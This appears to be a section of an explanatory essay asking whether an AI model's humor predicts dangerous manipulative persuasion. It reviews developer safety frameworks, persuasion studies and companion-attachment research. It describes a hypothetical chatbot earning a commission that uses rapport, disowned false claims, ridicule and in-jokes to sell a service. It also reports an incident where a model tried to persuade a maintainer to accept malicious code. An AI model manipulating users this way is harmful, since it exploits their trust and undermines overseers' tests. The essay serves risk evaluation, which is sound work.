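A developer can test whether a new model could manipulate people by having it try to change their minds and measuring the results, so it doesn't have to infer this from the model's jokes. Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) both support such tests, but developers disagree about whether persuasion is among the most severe risks.

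### Persuasion in developers' safety frameworks

In a frontier safety framework, a developer publishes a list of the dangerous abilities it will watch for and its plan for responding if a model has them. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that Google DeepMind had added harmful manipulation to its list. A model reaches the critical level if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes contexts, likely causing severe harm. Before releasing such a model, the company has to show in detail how it has reduced the risk. In April 2026 the company also added lower warning levels in some areas, without naming them in the announcement.

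The threshold contains no numbers, so someone has to judge what counts as substantial or severe. King (2026) calls it "exploratory" in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*.

In its first framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. A model would have reached the highest risk level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas and no longer includes persuasion. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion risk through its Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

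OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now see persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejected the argument and reported that OpenAI's o3 model had recommended restoring persuasion, at least as a research category.

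Google's threshold and OpenAI's old one both depend on what people end up believing or doing, so a model could be extremely funny without reaching either.

### What the official tests measure

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes the procedure:

1. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100.
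2. Some then chatted with the model for at least five turns, while a control group read cards that favored one side.
3. The model always had a hidden goal. In one version the researchers told it to use particular manipulative tactics, and in another they told it not to deceive anyone.
4. Participants rated the belief again and decided whether to commit to an action and put money behind it.

The model used manipulative tactics most often when told to, and it was least effective on health topics. How often it used the tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. Jokes are less closely related to manipulation than these tactics are, so counting jokes would probably predict success even less well.

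The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that the institute has run dozens of studies of AI influence over two years, with more than 80,000 participants. It also describes an incident in which a model working on a cybersecurity challenge tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), from AISI and several universities, compared models with skilled human persuaders. They measured how far a text conversation moved people's views on UK policies, on a 100-point scale, relative to a chat about an unrelated topic.

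| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

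When the researchers limited the AI's messages to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. People's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their enjoyment fell by 6. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from the amount of information it provides, although charm may also have contributed, since enjoyment fell too. Surprisingly, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had made things up.

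None of these tests appears to score humor. Enjoyment is related to humor, but people can enjoy a conversation that has no jokes.

### How humor could serve manipulation

Suppose the chatbot in the spice-rack example earns a commission when its user buys a tax service. It could use humor in at least four ways to make the sale.

| Route | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rapport that lowers scrutiny | She enjoys its jokes and doesn't compare prices | Partly shown for humor by people, conjectured for chatbots |
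| A claim disowned as a joke | "People who file their own taxes go to prison. Kidding!" | Conjectured |
| Ridicule that discourages dissent | "Do it yourself? Let's ask the spice rack how that's going." | Conjectured |
| In-jokes that build attachment | The spice rack becomes a running joke, and she doesn't want to switch to another service | Conjectured, though a friendly manner does increase attachment |

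Humorous health posts can make readers like the source, which improves their attitudes. Language models already use appeals based on liking. *Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025) found "liking and sympathy" in 27.1% of 517 persuasive texts by older models, and appeals to what other people do in 59%. But the study did not measure humor or test whether the texts persuaded anyone. Liking a speaker also does not necessarily mean checking the speaker's claims less carefully, and the podcast experiment on organ donation found no significant effect of humor through reduced counterarguing.

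Disowning a claim as a joke may be a poor way to change beliefs, because people who dismiss a message as a joke tend to agree with it less. But it could still protect the persuader. If the user objects to the remark about prison, the chatbot can say it was only joking, and a test that counts false claims might not count the remark.

Ridicule might make a user drop a reasonable objection to avoid looking foolish. But people often fear ridicule because others are watching, and in a private chat no one else is watching. The people who disagreed with the mocking coffee advertisement described earlier were also the least amused by it, so ridicule could easily drive away the users it was meant to persuade.

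### Attachment to companion chatbots

The best evidence on attachment comes from an experiment in which humor was one part of a friendly personality. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of Llama 3.1 70B every weekday for four weeks. The researchers steered the model's activations to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warmer versions' replies contained more jokes, but also simulated emotions, claims of personal experience and more expressions of interest in the user.

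In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people felt an average of 6 points sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended, and this sadness grew over the month. They also relied on the warm versions slightly more and were slightly more comfortable telling them personal things.

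Overall, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that the warm versions produced one additional case for every 23 people, an increase of

1 / 23 = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points.

Attachment peaked with a moderately warm version, so a chatbot that joked constantly might be less effective than one that joked occasionally.

The study cannot show how much of this was due to humor. Another result counts against the in-joke route. Some participants used a model that could draw on their earlier conversations, which a running joke would require, but this made little difference to attachment. Even without that memory, people thought the warm versions were more personalized than the cold ones. A friendly manner can therefore make a chatbot seem to know its user well, just as a joke that would suit almost anyone can seem tailored to one person.

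Attachment also differs from trust. Humor briefly lowered trust in Jonas and Taddicken's study, but the AI in that study was presenting science rather than serving as a companion. A study of humor in AI companions would need to vary the jokes separately from other signs of friendliness and measure both trust and attachment.

### Seeking understanding or seeking an effect

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished communicative action, in which people try to reach a mutual understanding, from strategic action, in which a speaker tries to produce a particular result. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) used the idea of communicative action to study persuasion by three older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models replied to posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them.

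Researchers used classifiers to check the replies for nine social qualities, including knowledge, trust, similarity and fun. They compared the replies with human comments that had changed the original poster's mind.

| Quality | Odds of appearing in the models' replies, compared with successful human comments |
|---|---|
| Fun | 70% higher |
| Similarity | 39% lower |
| Knowledge | 47% lower |

Successful human comments differed from unsuccessful ones most in knowledge and similarity. Even so, crowdworkers who compared 100 pairs of replies thought GPT-3.5 Turbo's was more likely to change the poster's mind in 83% of them. These judgments were guesses, because the original posters never saw the models' replies.

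Nearly every model reply expressed trust, often by starting with "I understand your perspective". This phrase is not evidence that a model understands its reader if the model writes it to almost everyone. A joke may likewise sound like a sign of shared understanding when the speaker only wants a result.

"What's due this time?" could be communicative if the chatbot is using the joke to find out what the user is putting off and help her with it, or strategic if it is using the joke to embarrass her into buying a tax service. Both jokes could have the same wording and get the same laugh, so a humor score would not distinguish them. An experimenter could tell half of the chatbots that they earn a commission on the service and compare their jokes with those of the other half. If the chatbots told about the commission joked more about the user's failings just before recommending the service, that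 would be evidence of strategic humor.

### Harmful content in funny outputs

Training a model to be funnier could make its jokes more harmful, even if it never tries to manipulate anyone. Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Undermines Safety*, gave six open models 10,000 joke setups from Reddit. The setups were neutral, but their original punchlines had relied on stereotypes. Each model wrote five punchlines for each setup in its own style and five in the style of each of 50 comedians:

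10,000 × 6 × 5 × 51 = 15.3 million jokes.

A classifier labeled 54.9% of the jokes in the models' own style as stereotypical, and 59.1% of those in a comedian's style. These rates would probably be lower for ordinary jokes, because the researchers chose setups that had already led people to stereotypes. The toxicity measurements are less certain, since one classifier labeled 70.9% of the jokes in the models' own style as toxic, while a language model judge labeled 34.6%.

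The researchers also scored each joke for humor with a program trained on Reddit votes. The highest-scoring punchlines averaged 0.834 if they contained no stereotype and 0.891 if they contained a strong one, a difference of about 7%. When a language model judged the jokes, its humor ratings correlated with stereotyping at 0.10 and with toxicity at 0.21. These links are weak, but a developer that generated many jokes and kept only the highest-scoring ones would still tend to select more harmful jokes.

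Asking for inoffensive jokes helped only a little. In one model, OLMo 2 13B, it reduced the share of stereotypical jokes from 60.9% to 51.6% and the share of toxic ones from 48.2% to 46.3%.

It is less clear that people, like the programs, rate stereotypical humor as funnier. Dogra and colleagues also examined satirical headlines that three models had written and people had rated as funny or not. Their percentages imply that 25 of the 117 funny headlines (21%) were stereotypical, compared with 21 of the 158 unfunny ones (13%). That gap could plausibly be due to chance.

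Stereotypes are convenient for joke-writers because nearly everyone recognizes them. The writer needs only a generic model of the audience, though relying on one may offend a particular listener. Stereotype jokes could be used to ridicule people, but producing them does not show that a language model has any special ability to manipulate the person it is talking to.

### Reasons for less alarm

The same abilities have good uses. Humor can help people learn and draw their attention to corrections of false claims, although a joke that makes a tax deadline memorable could also make a false deadline memorable. Humor may also comfort people. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study felt slightly better after talking to the warm versions than after talking to the cold ones, but the benefit shrank over the month, and the warm versions did not improve emotional or social health.

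Another reason for less alarm is that success in experiments may not carry over to ordinary life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI's persuasive power outside studies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that models may find it hard to turn their ability into real influence. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

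But the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and a chatbot can talk to the same person many times. Humor might matter most by bringing people back, rather than by making any one message more convincing.

Some of the disagreement depends on what counts as persuasion. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, counts changing people's emotions and attention to get them to do something, and lists top comedians among examples of the highest human ability. A model that can reliably amuse people would then already have part of a persuader's skill, which makes step 4 partly true by definition. That wouldn't settle whether the model could convince the user to buy a tax service.

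### Humor as a warning sign

Humor could still be a useful warning sign if funny models were usually dangerous persuaders and unfunny ones usually weren't. Suppose 10 out of 100 models could manipulate people at a dangerous level. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Test | Dangerous models it flags | Safe models it flags | Share of flagged models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humor score | 6 of 10 | 27 of 90 | 18% |
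| Direct persuasion test | 9 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 50% |

The humor score would produce false alarms because a model can be funny from imitating comedians or from being trained to be witty. It would also miss dangerous models that persuade with long lists of facts and never joke. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that such models are a realistic concern.

Direct tests can also fail. They can raise false alarms about models that persuade paid participants but would have little influence on anyone else. They could also miss a model that becomes persuasive only after getting to know someone, since Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations were between strangers and typically lasted 14 minutes. MindGames showed that a model can be much more successful when it has information about its listener.

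How funny a model is should therefore affect which tests a developer runs more than how dangerous the developer considers the model. High average joke ratings from strangers give the developer little reason to act. A model that passes the swap test can use what it learns about individuals, so the developer could run a persuasion test over several weeks with the same participants, allowing jokes in half of the conversations and forbidding them in the rest.

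Developers should always test persuasion directly, even when a model's humor score is low. A developer could lower the score just by telling the model to be serious, and the model would still have as much information about its users as before.
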